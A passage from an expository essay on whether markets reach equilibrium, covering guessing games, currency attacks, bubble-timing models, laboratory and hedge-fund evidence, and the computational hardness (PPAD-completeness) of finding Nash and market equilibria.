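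Some people who worked out the equilibrium did not choose it. Nagel and colleagues read 50 comments from German readers who had explained the full argument. Twenty-one of these readers chose a number between 0 and 1, and lost. The other 29 chose higher numbers because they doubted that everyone else would reason that far. One reader tested the game on 150 people online, found a winning number of 14.81, and entered 14.2, narrowly missing the prize. This was the right method, because a player who knows the equilibrium still has to guess how many others will play it.

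### Limited reasoning and sudden crowding

In the guessing game, limited reasoning keeps the result away from equilibrium in a fairly consistent direction. Evans and Prokopenko (2022), in *Bounded strategic reasoning explains crisis emergence in multi-agent market games*, simulate a market in which limited reasoning instead causes sudden jumps. A hundred computer agents repeatedly decide whether to enter a market. Entering is profitable only if the share of agents who enter stays below a fixed capacity, say 60%. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each agent enters at random with a probability of about 60%. The number entering then varies a little from round to round, and very large changes are rare.

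The simulated agents don't play this equilibrium. The simplest ones enter if entering would have been profitable last time, so they all arrive and leave together. The others reason about what agents with less reasoning power will do, up to a limit that differs from agent to agent and rises over time. Entry averaged close to capacity, but with more large jumps. Evans and Prokopenko call a change in entry a crisis if it is at least three standard deviations from the average change. A normal distribution would produce a crisis in 0.3% of rounds, but the simulated market produced one in 0.7% to 2.3%, depending on capacity, with no outside news. Large changes also tended to follow one another, as they do in real markets. The market was most turbulent when many agents had similar reasoning power, because they then made the same choice at the same time.

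The model has no prices, so a "crisis" is only a jump in the number of participants. Its agents' reasoning also improves by a fixed amount every round, whereas Nagel's students kept taking about two steps of reasoning. So the simulation shows that limited reasoning could produce market-like jumps without news, but gives little evidence of how many real jumps have this cause.

### When small private doubts settle the outcome

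Like the block sale, an attack on a currency can have several equilibria, so even perfect reasoners have to guess what the others will do. Suppose a central bank is defending a fixed exchange rate. Betting against the currency costs a speculator 0.4 and pays 1 if the bank gives up. The bank gives up if the fraction of speculators who attack is at least $\theta$, which measures the bank's strength. If everybody knows that $\theta$ is 0.5, there are two equilibria. In one, everyone attacks, the bank gives up, and each speculator gains 0.6. In the other, nobody attacks, because a speculator who attacked alone would lose 0.4.

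Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 1998 that this can change completely if each speculator has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of $\theta$. If $\theta$ is below 0, the bank gives up without any attack, so anyone whose estimate is well below 0 attacks. Someone whose estimate is just above the range where others attack thinks that about half of them have lower estimates, and so may attack as well. The attacking range therefore spreads upwards. Nobody attacks a bank that could survive an attack by everyone, and the range where people refuse spreads downwards in the same way until the two ranges meet at a single point.

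To find it, consider a speculator whose estimate is exactly at the meeting point $\theta^*$. This speculator has no idea how their own estimate ranks among the others, so every fraction of attackers from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance that the fraction is at least $\theta^*$ is $1-\theta^*$. The speculator is indifferent if this equals the cost of the bet, so

$$1-\theta^*=0.4,\qquad \theta^*=0.6.$$

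The bank gives up if its strength is below 0.6 and survives otherwise. This is the only equilibrium as long as the estimates contain some error, however small. With errors of at most 0.01, everyone with an estimate of 0.5 knows that the bank won't give up on its own but would give up under a large enough attack, and knows that the others know it. But this isn't common knowledge, because a long enough chain of "others may think that others may think" ends at a bank that gives up on its own. Ann and Ben's bet on the harvest failed for a similar reason.

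Nagel's results make it doubtful that speculators would reason through so many steps. They may not need to, since someone who treats every fraction of attackers as equally likely reaches the same answer in one step. When Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested a game of this kind in 2004, most subjects attacked on one side of a threshold and refused on the other. But they did so even when $\theta$ was public, where the theory allows several equilibria, so uncertainty from private information may not explain their use of thresholds.

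Applying the result to financial markets is also a problem because everyone can see prices. George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning showed in 2006 that if a price reveals enough of what traders know, it can work like a public announcement and bring back several equilibria.

### Why traders might ride a bubble

A currency speculator only has to decide whether to attack, but a trader who wants to profit from a bubble also has to decide when to sell. The trader wants to hold on for as much of the rise as possible and still sell before the crash. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) showed that under these conditions a bubble can last even after enough traders to end it know that the price is too high.

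In their model, enthusiasts who believe in a new economic era keep a share's price growing faster than the interest rate. This growth is justified at first, but stops being justified at some date that nobody observes. The rational traders find this out one after another, and none knows how many others found out earlier. No single trader can burst the bubble by selling, because the enthusiasts will buy a certain number of shares at the going price. When a large enough fraction of the rational traders have sold, the price immediately drops to fundamental value.

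Suppose the price grows 30% a year faster than the interest rate, the news spreads evenly through the rational traders over four years, and the crash comes when half of them have sold. A trader who has just found out thinks the bubble is about equally likely to have begun on any date in the past four years. Suppose also that all the traders wait the same length of time between finding out and selling.

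When a trader's planned selling date arrives and the bubble is still there, at most half of the others can have found out before this trader did, or the crash would already have happened. As far as the trader knows, the crash is equally likely to come at any moment in the next two years, so the current risk of a crash is 50% a year. If the crash would take 40% off the price, the expected loss from staying is 20% a year, which is less than the extra growth of 30%, so the trader should stay. If it would take 60% off, the expected loss is 30% a year, which equals the extra growth, so the trader should sell.

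With these numbers the overpricing reaches 60% about three years after the bubble begins. By then half the traders have known about it for at least a year. That half sells just in time, and the other half suffers the crash. In general, traders sell when

$$h\beta=g-r,\qquad h=\frac{\lambda}{1-e^{-\lambda\eta\kappa}},$$

where $\beta$ is the fraction of the price that a crash would remove, $g-r$ is the extra growth, $\eta$ is how long the news takes to spread and $\kappa$ is the fraction of traders who must sell. The genuine boom ends at rate $\lambda$. The example takes $\lambda$ to be close to zero, so the risk of a crash, $h$, is $1/(\eta\kappa)=1/2$.

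The usual argument against bubbles works like elimination in the guessing game. A bubble can't last forever, so everyone plans to sell just before it ends, which makes it end sooner. Everyone then plans to sell even earlier, and so on until there is no bubble. Abreu and Brunnermeier show that in their model this reasoning stops before it eliminates the bubble, because each time the crash moves earlier, the bubble is smaller when it bursts, and traders risk less by staying in. Their equilibrium is unique, given a mild restriction on what traders believe about one another. There is no bubble if the news reaches everyone at once.

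The bubble's existence also doesn't become common knowledge before the crash. In the example, half the traders know about the bubble after two years, but it takes four years before half the traders know that half of them know, and by then the bubble has burst.

A public event can therefore matter even if it contains no news about the share, because it lets traders sell at the same time. If too few traders are aware of the bubble for their selling to burst it, the sellers learn that the bubble is younger than some had feared. They then buy back in, and the bubble is less likely to burst for a while.

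The model doesn't explain the enthusiasts, who pay for everyone else's profits, so the equilibrium is only among the rational traders. It also assumes that the price doesn't move until selling reaches the critical amount. If the price fell a little with every sale and nothing else affected it, traders could work out from it how many others had sold, and their uncertainty would disappear. Abreu and Brunnermeier believe that their main results would hold in a model with noisier prices, but they don't prove it.

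### The risk that others become more mistaken

Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, distinguish the danger of misjudging when others will act from *noise-trader risk*, the danger that noise traders will push a wrong price even further from fundamental value. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann modelled noise-trader risk in 1990, assuming that rational traders dislike risk and have to sell soon. The traders in *Bubbles and Crashes*, by contrast, don't mind risk and can wait as long as they like.

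Consider a share that pays a certain dividend of \$5 every year forever. If a bank deposit pays 5%, the share's fundamental value is \$100, and nothing about the company can ever change it. But some traders misjudge next year's price, by an amount that varies unpredictably, and their moods move the price up and down by about \$5. A rational trader who must sell next year bears this risk. Suppose such traders want an extra 50 cents a year for it. The share must then sell for \$90 on average. At that price the money would earn \$4.50 in the bank, so the dividend leaves 50 cents over. In general, if the noise traders' errors average zero, the average discount is

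$$\frac{aV}{r},$$

where $a$ is risk aversion per share held, $V$ is the variance of the price and $r$ is the interest rate. (In the example $a$ is 0.02 per dollar and $V$ is 25.)

Rational traders know that the share is worth \$100, and would buy it at \$90 if they could keep it forever. But buying is risky for those who will have to sell later, because the price might be \$80 by then. Betting against noise traders is also risky when they are too optimistic. If they push the price to \$110, a trader can sell borrowed shares and profit when the price returns to \$100, but may have to buy them back at \$120 first. Noise traders don't necessarily go broke. If they are too optimistic on average, they hold more of the risky share than rational traders do, and can earn more on average by bearing the risk that they create.

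In both theories, a wrong price can survive even though all the rational traders are playing best responses, but the predicted trades differ. With noise-trader risk, rational traders bet against an overpriced share, but too cautiously to correct the price, whereas in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model they own the share.

### Bubbles in the laboratory

Nobody can observe the fundamental value of a real share, so it is hard to tell whether the share is overpriced. In a laboratory the experimenter can set that value, as Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams did in 1988. In a typical market, nine people traded a share for 15 periods in a double auction. At the end of each period every share paid its owner 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents, with equal probability. The average dividend was 24 cents, and after the last one the share was worthless. Its fundamental value was therefore \$3.60 at the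 start, \$3.36 after one dividend, and so on down to 24 cents in the last period. All the traders knew the possible dividends and their probabilities. Some started with more shares and others with more cash, but everyone's holdings had the same expected value, \$13.05.

If it were common knowledge that everyone was rational and didn't mind risk, nobody would pay more than 24 cents in the last period. Knowing this, nobody would pay more than 48 cents in the period before, and so on back to the start. But 14 of 22 markets produced a bubble and then a crash. Prices typically started below \$3.60, climbed well above fundamental value while that value was falling, and collapsed near the end. Experience made bubbles less likely but did not eliminate them. Only four markets seemed to settle at fundamental value early, and all of their traders had played before.

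Smith and his co-authors suggested that people had the same information about dividends but weren't sure how the others would behave. Someone who expects to find a buyer at \$4 can sensibly pay \$3.50 for a share worth \$2. That would make these markets a version of Keynes's contest. Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott tested this explanation in 2001 by letting each person either buy or sell, but not both, so nobody could buy a share in the hope of reselling it at a higher price. Bubbles still appeared, which suggests that some buyers misunderstood what the shares were worth.

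The shares' falling value may cause part of the mispricing, since most people are used to shares whose value grows. Michael Kirchler, Jürgen Huber and Thomas Stöckl reported in 2012 that mispricing shrank considerably when they described the shares as stock in a gold mine that was running out.

But confusion can't be the whole explanation. In 2014 Stephen Cheung, Morten Hedegaard and Stefan Palan trained people to understand the asset's falling value. Traders in only some of the markets knew that everyone else had been trained too, and prices in those markets stayed closer to fundamental value. The training was the same in all the markets, so the improvement must have come from what people expected of one another. It seems that some people in these markets are confused, and that others understand the value but reasonably expect to trade with people who don't.

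### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

Professional investors are harder to dismiss as confused. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) looked at what 53 American hedge fund managers owned from 1998 to 2000. It focused on the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales, which were mostly technology shares. Their prices roughly quadrupled in about two years, peaked in March 2000, and lost more than half of their gains by the end of that year.

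At the peak, the managers had 31% of their share portfolios in this group, compared with 21% for the market. They had raised the proportion from 16% to 29% in the third quarter of 1999, just before prices nearly doubled. The official filings behind these figures leave out short sales, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also checked how the funds' monthly returns moved with technology shares, and found that short sales had not cancelled out the funds' exposure.

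The managers also timed their sales well. They owned 0.54% of the average technology company one quarter before its shares peaked and 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter, and they sold more afterwards. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings each quarter would have beaten similar shares by about 4.5% over the next quarter. Copying their other holdings would have given no such advantage. This suggests that the managers knew technology prices were too high, though twelve quarters of data are too few to rule out luck.

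The experience of two of the largest fund managers shows why it was hard to stay out of technology shares. Tiger Management refused to buy them. Investors withdrew about a quarter of the assets of one of its funds in the last three months of 1999, and Tiger announced the fund's liquidation in March 2000, just as technology shares began to fall. Soros Fund Management had been cautious too, but in the third quarter of 1999 it raised technology from less than 20% of its shareholdings to about 60%. It attracted new money but kept the shares slightly too long. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," said Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed its main fund.

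Tiger's fate fits the theory of noise-trader risk, because its investors wouldn't wait for prices to return to fundamental value. But that theory doesn't explain why hedge funds as a group owned more of the overpriced shares than the average investor did. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (Griffin, Harris and colleagues, 2011) reports the same pattern in broader data. Hedge funds were the most aggressive institutional buyers before March 2000. Institutions of all kinds then sold together, while individuals bought even faster. This is roughly what Abreu and Brunnermeier's model predicts, with individual investors as the enthusiasts.

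The evidence doesn't show that traders learned of the bubble at different times, which is the central assumption of that model. In another 1990 paper, De Long and his co-authors described traders who buy after prices rise, and showed that rational traders might buy first to sell to them. That would also lead hedge funds to hold overpriced shares during a bubble. The data also can't show how much the hedge funds affected prices, since the funds owned only about 0.3% of all American shares.

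Still, the bubble gives little reason to think that the hedge funds were failing to play best responses, because buying may be the best response when others are pushing a price up. Some bubbles are therefore compatible with equilibrium, at least among the rational traders. To refute equilibrium, an economist would have to show that traders could have expected to do better with another strategy. Lei, Noussair and Plott came close to showing this when they banned resale, because a buyer who overpays for dividends and can't resell loses money on average, whatever the other traders do. Nobody has shown anything similar for the hedge funds of 1999. The best-known fund that refused to buy technology shares had to close, even though it was right about their value.

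## How hard it is to compute an equilibrium

Traders can't play an equilibrium unless they, or the market as a whole, find one. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but no known method finds one quickly in every large game, and there is fairly good evidence that no such method exists. How much this matters for markets depends on whether trading resembles the hard games.

### What the existence proof leaves out

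A single unknown price is easy to find. Suppose buyers want more shares than sellers offer at a price of \$0, and fewer at \$1,000. If buyers still want more than sellers offer at \$500, the equilibrium price is between \$500 and \$1,000. Otherwise, it is \$500 or lower. Testing the midpoint of the remaining range halves it each time, so twenty tests find the equilibrium price to within a tenth of a cent.

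This no longer works with two unknowns. In the block sale, a pair of mixed strategies is a point in a square, with fund A's probability of selling today along the bottom and fund B's up the side. Nash's proof shifts each point towards strategies that earn more, and an equilibrium is a point that doesn't move. We can draw a fine grid over the square and colour each grid point by the direction of its shift, with red for right, yellow for up, and black for down or left. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) explains why some cell of such a grid must have all three colours at its corners. The shifts there conflict, so if the grid is fine enough, the cell contains an approximate equilibrium. But the colours of the points already tried don't show which half of the square to search next.

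The proof that this cell exists does suggest a way to find it. Red meets yellow at only one place on the edge of the square. A search can start there and follow the border between red and yellow inwards. The border cannot leave the square anywhere else, so it must end inside, and it can end only where it meets black. But it may wind through a large part of the grid first. With 100 lines in each direction, the grid has 10,000 points if there are two unknowns and $10^{20}$ if there are ten.

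One could instead guess which pure strategies each player uses. In a two-player game, a correct guess leaves only a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. But a player with 50 pure strategies could be using any of about $10^{15}$ sets of them. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, from 1964, avoids guessing by following a path that always leads to an equilibrium, but in some games the path is exponentially long.

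### The end-of-line problem

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. P is the class of problems with such a method. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding them takes much longer. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. The hardest problems in NP are called *NP-complete*. A fast method for any one would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

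Finding a Nash equilibrium is probably not NP-complete, because an equilibrium always exists. If one could turn any logical puzzle into a game whose equilibria revealed whether the puzzle had a solution, then for an unsolvable puzzle, an equilibrium would be a short proof that no solution exists. Complexity theorists think it is almost as unlikely that every unsolvable puzzle has such a short proof as that P equals NP.

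Christos Papadimitriou therefore defined another class in 1991, called PPAD, for "polynomial parity argument on a directed graph". It is built around one problem, *End of the Line*. Imagine $2^n$ places, each labelled with a string of $n$ zeros and ones. A short program $S$ takes any label and gives the next place, and another, $P$, gives the previous one. Two places are connected if each program leads from one to the other. Every place then has at most one neighbour on each side, so the places form separate lines and loops. The place $0^n$, whose label is all zeros, starts a line. The task is to find some other place where a line starts or stops, which means an $x$ such that

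$$P(S(x))\neq x\qquad\text{or}\qquad S(P(x))\neq x\neq 0^n.$$

A solution must exist because the line that starts at $0^n$ has to stop somewhere. A solution is easy to check, but finding one by following the line may take too long to be practical. With $n=100$ there are about $10^{30}$ places, and a computer visiting a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years to visit them all.

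A problem is in PPAD if a fast program can translate it into End of the Line, and *PPAD-complete* if a fast program can also translate End of the Line into it. A fast method for one PPAD-complete problem would solve them all. Goldberg concedes that PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-completeness, because PPAD problems would all be easy if P equalled NP, and researchers had by then found only a handful of PPAD-complete problems, compared with thousands of NP-complete ones. The main reason to think End of the Line is hard is that $S$ and $P$ can be any programs, and nobody knows how to find the end of such a line without following it.

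### Games and market prices

In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou published a proof that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two-player games. This surprised people who had hoped those games would be easy, as they are when one player's gain is always the other's loss. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) showed in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that even approximating an equilibrium is PPAD-complete if the permitted error has to shrink as the game grows, for instance if it must be at most $1/n$ in a game with $n$ strategies per player.

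Competitive equilibrium prices can be as hard to compute as Nash equilibria. In an exchange economy, each trader sells the goods they start with at the going prices and buys the bundle they like best. If every extra unit of a good is worth the same to a given trader, a computer can find the equilibrium prices in polynomial time. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2009) showed in *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* that the problem becomes PPAD-complete if the value of an extra unit can drop just once, after the trader has bought a certain amount. Their proof turns any two-player game into a market. Each strategy has a corresponding good whose price lies between 1 and 2, and the amount above 1 represents the probability of that strategy. They choose the traders' preferences so that the market clears only at prices that describe an approximate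 Nash equilibrium of the game.

Prices that only roughly clear the market can be just as hard to find. *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) studies buyers with fixed budgets, again with values that fall as they buy more. It proves that finding prices that bring supply and demand within any fixed fraction below 1/11 of each other for every good is PPAD-complete. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) raises the limit to 1/9. If there are a million units of each good, for example, it is hard in the worst case to find prices that keep the surplus or shortage of every good to at most 110,000 units.

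One could also relax the other half of the definition and let buyers accept bundles that are worse than the best they can afford. A fast method can clear the market exactly while giving each buyer at least half of the best possible satisfaction. Deligkas and colleagues showed that, for a broad class of markets, reducing the shortfall in satisfaction below some fixed level is hard if and only if the *PCP-for-PPAD conjecture* is true. The conjecture is that a certain PPAD-complete problem, satisfying a network of simple arithmetic rules, stays hard even if a solver may break a small fixed fraction of the rules and satisfy the rest only approximately.

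OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture in 2026. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) mentions the announcement but still assumes the conjecture, and derives from it a similar hardness result for markets that divide places or objects among people. These results may only rule out fast methods that keep the shortfall tiny, though, so a fast method might still get buyers much more than half of what they want.

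Finding equilibrium prices is easy, however, if there are only a few goods, or if the goods are *gross substitutes*, which means that a rise in one good's price never reduces demand for another. Two similar bank shares may be gross substitutes. A share and an option that insures it probably aren't, because some people want the option only if they hold the share.

### What fast methods can guarantee

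Hardness results for exact equilibria don't rule out efficient methods for finding approximate ones. To compare these methods, computer scientists rescale payoffs so that the worst possible outcome is 0 and the best is 1. The error is then the most any player could gain by changing only their own strategy, as a fraction of that range.

An early method by Daskalakis, Aranyak Mehta and Papadimitriou guarantees an error of at most 1/2 in two-player games. It starts with any strategy for the first player and gives the second player a best response to it. It then finds the first player's best response to the second player's strategy, and the first player tosses a coin to choose between the old strategy and the new one. Each player's strategy is a best response at least half the time, so neither can gain more than half the range of payoffs by switching strategies.

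*A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) reduced the guaranteed error from the previous record of 1/3 to about 0.3095. OpenAI's Codex developed the algorithm and the proof.

This is an advance in computer science, but the guarantee is useless to most traders. Suppose a fund trades a \$10 million position and could gain or lose 5% on it. The range is \$1 million, so the fund might still earn \$309,500 more by changing its strategy. That is about 31 times its expected profit if it expects to make 0.1%, or \$10,000, on the trade. The guarantee isn't much better for predicting prices. In the block sale the range is 6, so it allows a gain of 1.86. That is almost enough to allow an outcome in which both funds always sell today, at a price well below that of either pure equilibrium.

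On many games the algorithm will do better than its guarantee, and the fund can easily check, because calculating a best response to known strategies is quick. What nobody has is a fast method that always gets the error down to a fraction of a percent. The best general method for two-player games uses the fact that there is always an approximate equilibrium in which each player mixes evenly over a fairly short list of strategies, and tries all such lists. With $N$ strategies per player and error $\varepsilon$, it takes about

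$$N^{(\log N)/\varepsilon^2}$$

steps. Halving the error multiplies the exponent by four, so a search of a million steps becomes one of about $10^{24}$. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, showed that over a wide range of errors no method can do much better, assuming the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture and a further hypothesis about how long End of the Line takes.

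The best guaranteed error rises with the number of players. It is 1/2 for three players, and a standard extension gives 2/3 for four and 8/9 for ten. Guaranteeing an error of 1 is trivial, since any strategies achieve it. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves, under the same hypothesis about End of the Line, that for every error below 1 there is some number of players at which no polynomial-time method can guarantee that error. This holds even if the method may ignore 99% of the players and find good strategies only for the rest.

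Goldberg cites a result of Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis that in some three-player games, strategies can be as far as possible from every exact equilibrium even when the error is small and players have almost nothing to gain by deviating. This may matter more to someone who wants to predict prices than the difficulty of reducing the error.

### A hypothesis that failed and one that survived

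The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, from 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of $n$ variables so that a list of conditions holds, where each condition involves only three variables. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero. OpenAI disproved it in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the new running time as roughly

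$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

This is still enormous, because the exponent is smaller than $n$ only by a factor that grows extremely slowly. The result doesn't show that P equals NP.

The lower bounds for approximate equilibria use a separate version of the hypothesis, about End of the Line. It states that if the programs $S$ and $P$ have total length $n$, solving the problem takes about $2^n$ steps, though the exponent may be smaller than $n$ by a factor of any fixed power of $\log n$. Translating End of the Line into 3-SAT and running the new algorithm reduces the exponent by less than a factor of $\log n$. Deng and colleagues point out that the End of the Line version already allows this.

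So the Nash lower bounds still hold, but only because the hypothesis behind them was loosely worded. Many researchers had relied for 27 years on a belief that turned out to be false, and the evidence for its PPAD counterpart is of much the same kind. If the counterpart is also false, it might be possible to find approximate equilibria faster than these bounds allow. The PPAD-completeness results would still hold, because they don't depend on either hypothesis.

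### When only the numbers matter

In a general game, a player's payoff can depend on who does what. On an exchange, a trader usually cares how many shares others are selling, not who the sellers are. The closest case that computer scientists have studied in depth is the *anonymous game*, in which a player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many others take each action. A simple example is the market-entry game of Evans and Prokopenko, where entering is worthwhile only if few enough others enter. Everyone in that game has the same payoffs, but in other anonymous games each player may respond differently to the same numbers.

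*On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (Liu, 2026) identifies the accuracy at which equilibria of anonymous games become hard to compute. With $n$ players and a fixed number of actions, polynomial-time methods can reach an error of $n^{-a}$ for any fixed $a$ between 0 and 1. At an error of $1/n$, no polynomial-time method works for games with three actions (say buy, sell and hold), assuming the PPAD version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. With only two actions, the problem is PPAD-complete if the error must be exponentially small.

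Suppose there are 10,000 traders, each with a range of \$1 million like the fund above. An error of $n^{-0.9}$ is about \$250, and an error of $1/n$ is \$100. The fund expected to make \$10,000, so the feasible accuracy is good enough for it. These results describe how running time grows with the number of traders, and don't guarantee anything for a particular number. But they suggest that computing an equilibrium is much less of a problem when traders respond only to totals.

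Anonymous games can be hard to solve because counts can reveal something about individuals. The expected number of sellers is 1 if two people each sell with probability 1/2, and also if one always sells and the other never does. But both sell a quarter of the time in the first case and never in the second, so the expected payoff can differ between the cases if it depends on whether both sell. Liu's proof builds on this, and uses games in which one more person's action can sharply change someone else's payoff. Price impact is usually more gradual, although a margin call, which forces a borrower to sell once the price falls far enough, creates a sudden jump.

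Anonymous games also count every player equally. If one fund sells as much as a thousand other traders, the number of sellers is a poor predictor of the price, and the fast methods no longer apply directly.

### Banks that insure one another's debts

Similar problems arise when banks owe one another money. After a shock, a regulator may want to know how much each bank can pay, but this depends on how much the others pay it. With ordinary debts this is easy to work out. The regulator can start by assuming that every bank pays in full, then reduce the payments of any bank that can't afford them, and repeat. The payments converge because they can only fall from one round to the next.

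A *credit default swap* is a contract that pays out if some other bank fails to pay its debts, so one bank can gain when another does worse. Suppose bank A owes bank B 100, and B owes 100 to somebody else. B's only asset is A's debt. A's only asset is a swap from a sound third bank that covers whatever B fails to pay. If A pays in full, B can too, so the swap pays nothing and A has no money. If A pays nothing, B pays nothing, so the swap pays 100 and A can pay in full. The regulator's method would alternate between these two cases forever. The only consistent solution is for A and B to pay 50 each.

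One loop like this is easy to solve by algebra, but a network can contain thousands that affect one another. Steffen Schuldenzucker, Sven Seuken and Stefano Battiston showed in 2017 that banks with debts and swaps can be arranged to carry out arithmetic, and that finding consistent payments is PPAD-complete even if a small fixed error is acceptable. Other researchers have since strengthened the result. The payments are the same kind of fixed point as a Nash equilibrium, though they aren't one themselves because no bank chooses a strategy. The difficulty matters in practice because a regulator testing a large network may be unable to predict which banks would fail.

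### If a computer can't find it

The computer scientist Kamal Jain concluded from results like these that if your laptop can't find the equilibrium, the market can't either. If a computer could imitate the procedures that people and machines in a market follow, and markets always reached equilibrium quickly, then simulating a market would be a fast way to solve PPAD-complete problems. So if no fast method exists, some markets don't reach equilibrium in any reasonable time. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) adds that anyone who thinks the existence of equilibria is relevant to debates about free markets should think the same of the difficulty of finding them.

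PPAD-completeness means that no fast method works for every game, but the hard games may be unusual. The proofs use games and markets built to imitate computer programs, and real trading may never produce anything like them. For games with random payoffs, Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta found a polynomial-time method that finds an equilibrium with high probability.

Chen, Deng and Teng also proved that, unless fast randomised methods can solve every problem in PPAD, some games stay hard even after small random amounts are added to their payoffs, so the difficulty isn't limited to rare combinations of numbers. Aaronson argues more generally that nobody has a good definition of a typical problem, so people who dismiss hard cases as untypical should explain what makes the real ones easy. Real markets aren't random games either, so the result of Bárány and his co-authors doesn't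 settle whether market equilibria are easy to compute.

Finance seems to offer such an explanation, because its standard models are easy to solve. Kyle's model of insider trading reduces to two equations in two unknowns, and so does the demand-schedule game with $N$ traders. Perhaps, then, traders can easily compute an equilibrium too.

Economists chose these models partly because they could solve them, which weakens this reply. Normal distributions and costs that depend on the square of a trader's holding make every best response a straight line, and a computer can solve even a large system of linear equations quickly. In Kühn and Lorenz's version of Kyle's model, the asset has a finite list of possible values, and there is no longer a neat formula for the equilibrium. That doesn't prove their version is hard to solve, since a problem without a formula may still have a fast method. But the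 fact that the textbook models are easy to solve is little evidence about how hard it is to compute an equilibrium in the markets they simplify.

It would help to have a hardness result, or a fast method, for games that follow the rules of a real exchange and have realistic payoffs. The anonymous games come closest, and they suggest that equilibria are easy to compute in many ordinary markets. There is less reason to think so for markets with a few large traders, or with derivatives that depend on one another. Even when the game is easy to solve, traders face another difficulty. A computer solving the game is given everyone's payoffs, while traders know only their own and would have to communicate or learn the rest.

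### Market efficiency and P = NP

Maymin (2009), in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, studies the weakest form of market efficiency, in which nobody can use past prices to predict future ones, rather than Nash equilibrium. He argues that prices can fully reflect past data only if investors can search all possible trading rules, and that this search is fast only if P equals NP. Since P probably doesn't equal NP, he concludes that markets probably aren't efficient and should become less efficient as data accumulates.

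Some trading rules look at whether the price rose or fell on each of the last three days, then either buy or stay out. There are eight possible patterns, so there are 256 such rules, and the number grows very quickly as the window gets longer. Maymin shows how to find the best rule for one asset in polynomial time, without testing them one by one. For each pattern that has occurred, the method adds up the returns that followed it, and the best rule buys after that pattern only if the total is positive.

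Maymin makes the problem hard by adding several assets and a limited budget. Choosing which patterns to buy after is then the *knapsack problem*, in which one packs the most valuable set of items into a bag of limited size. This problem is NP-complete, but it is one of the easiest such problems to approximate. In 1975, Oscar Ibarra and Chul Kim published a fast method that gets as close to the best value as one likes. If some rule would have earned \$1 million, investors can quickly find one that would have earned at least \$990,000. Maymin's general reply to arguments from approximation is that even a rare profitable strategy is worth finding, but in this case the approximation finds one.

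The argument also requires the window to grow in proportion to the data, because otherwise the number of patterns eventually stops growing. If investors have 1,000 days of prices and use a 50-day window, there are about $10^{15}$ possible patterns, but the data contains at most 950 of them, and nearly all of those appear only once. Nobody can tell from a single case whether a pattern predicts anything, so the amount of data limits these investors, however fast their computers are.

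To argue the converse, Maymin proposes using an efficient market to solve 3-SAT. Each variable becomes a security, and each condition becomes an order such as "buy A, buy B or sell C", which cancels the other two parts as soon as one goes through. If there is a profitable way to fill all the orders, traders in an efficient market should find it. Maymin acknowledges that exchanges don't offer orders that link three securities in this way. The larger problem is that weak-form efficiency only rules out predicting prices from past prices. It doesn't require other traders to solve whatever new puzzle someone submits, let alone within a fixed time.

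Fast computation wouldn't guarantee efficient markets. Even if P equalled NP, the hedge funds that held technology stocks during the bubble would still have had to guess when the others would sell.

As evidence, Maymin compares the returns from buying recent winners and selling recent losers, a strategy that investors probably didn't know about until 1993. The reported returns rose from −6.56% in 1927–1940 to 3.65% in 1941–1965 and 5.10% in 1965–1989, while the amount of share data grew about fourteenfold. Three periods are far too few to test the theory, since anything else that changed steadily over those decades could explain the rise just as well.

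A weaker version of the claim is plausible. Searching for patterns takes computing power and skilled people, so investors will stop when the next pattern would cost more to find than it would earn. Maymin objects that graduate students and hobbyists search without pay, but even they can't finish an exponentially long search. Some patterns will therefore remain in prices, much as prices in Grossman and Stiglitz's model leave out some private information because it is expensive to collect. This conclusion depends on what computing costs and doesn't require knowing whether P equals NP.

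## Whether traders can learn an equilibrium

Traders don't have to compute an equilibrium if experience leads them to one. Economists often give this reply to results showing that equilibria are hard to compute, and Nash's "mass action" argument relied on the same idea.

Traders can sometimes learn an equilibrium from experience alone. In the block sale with divisible blocks, two funds are in equilibrium when each sells 7/12 of its block on the first day. Suppose the two funds repeat the sale every week, and each chooses its best response to what the other did the week before. If both start by selling everything on the first day, their first-day sales in the following weeks are 3/8, 11/16 and then 17/32 of the block, and the gap from 7/12 halves every week.

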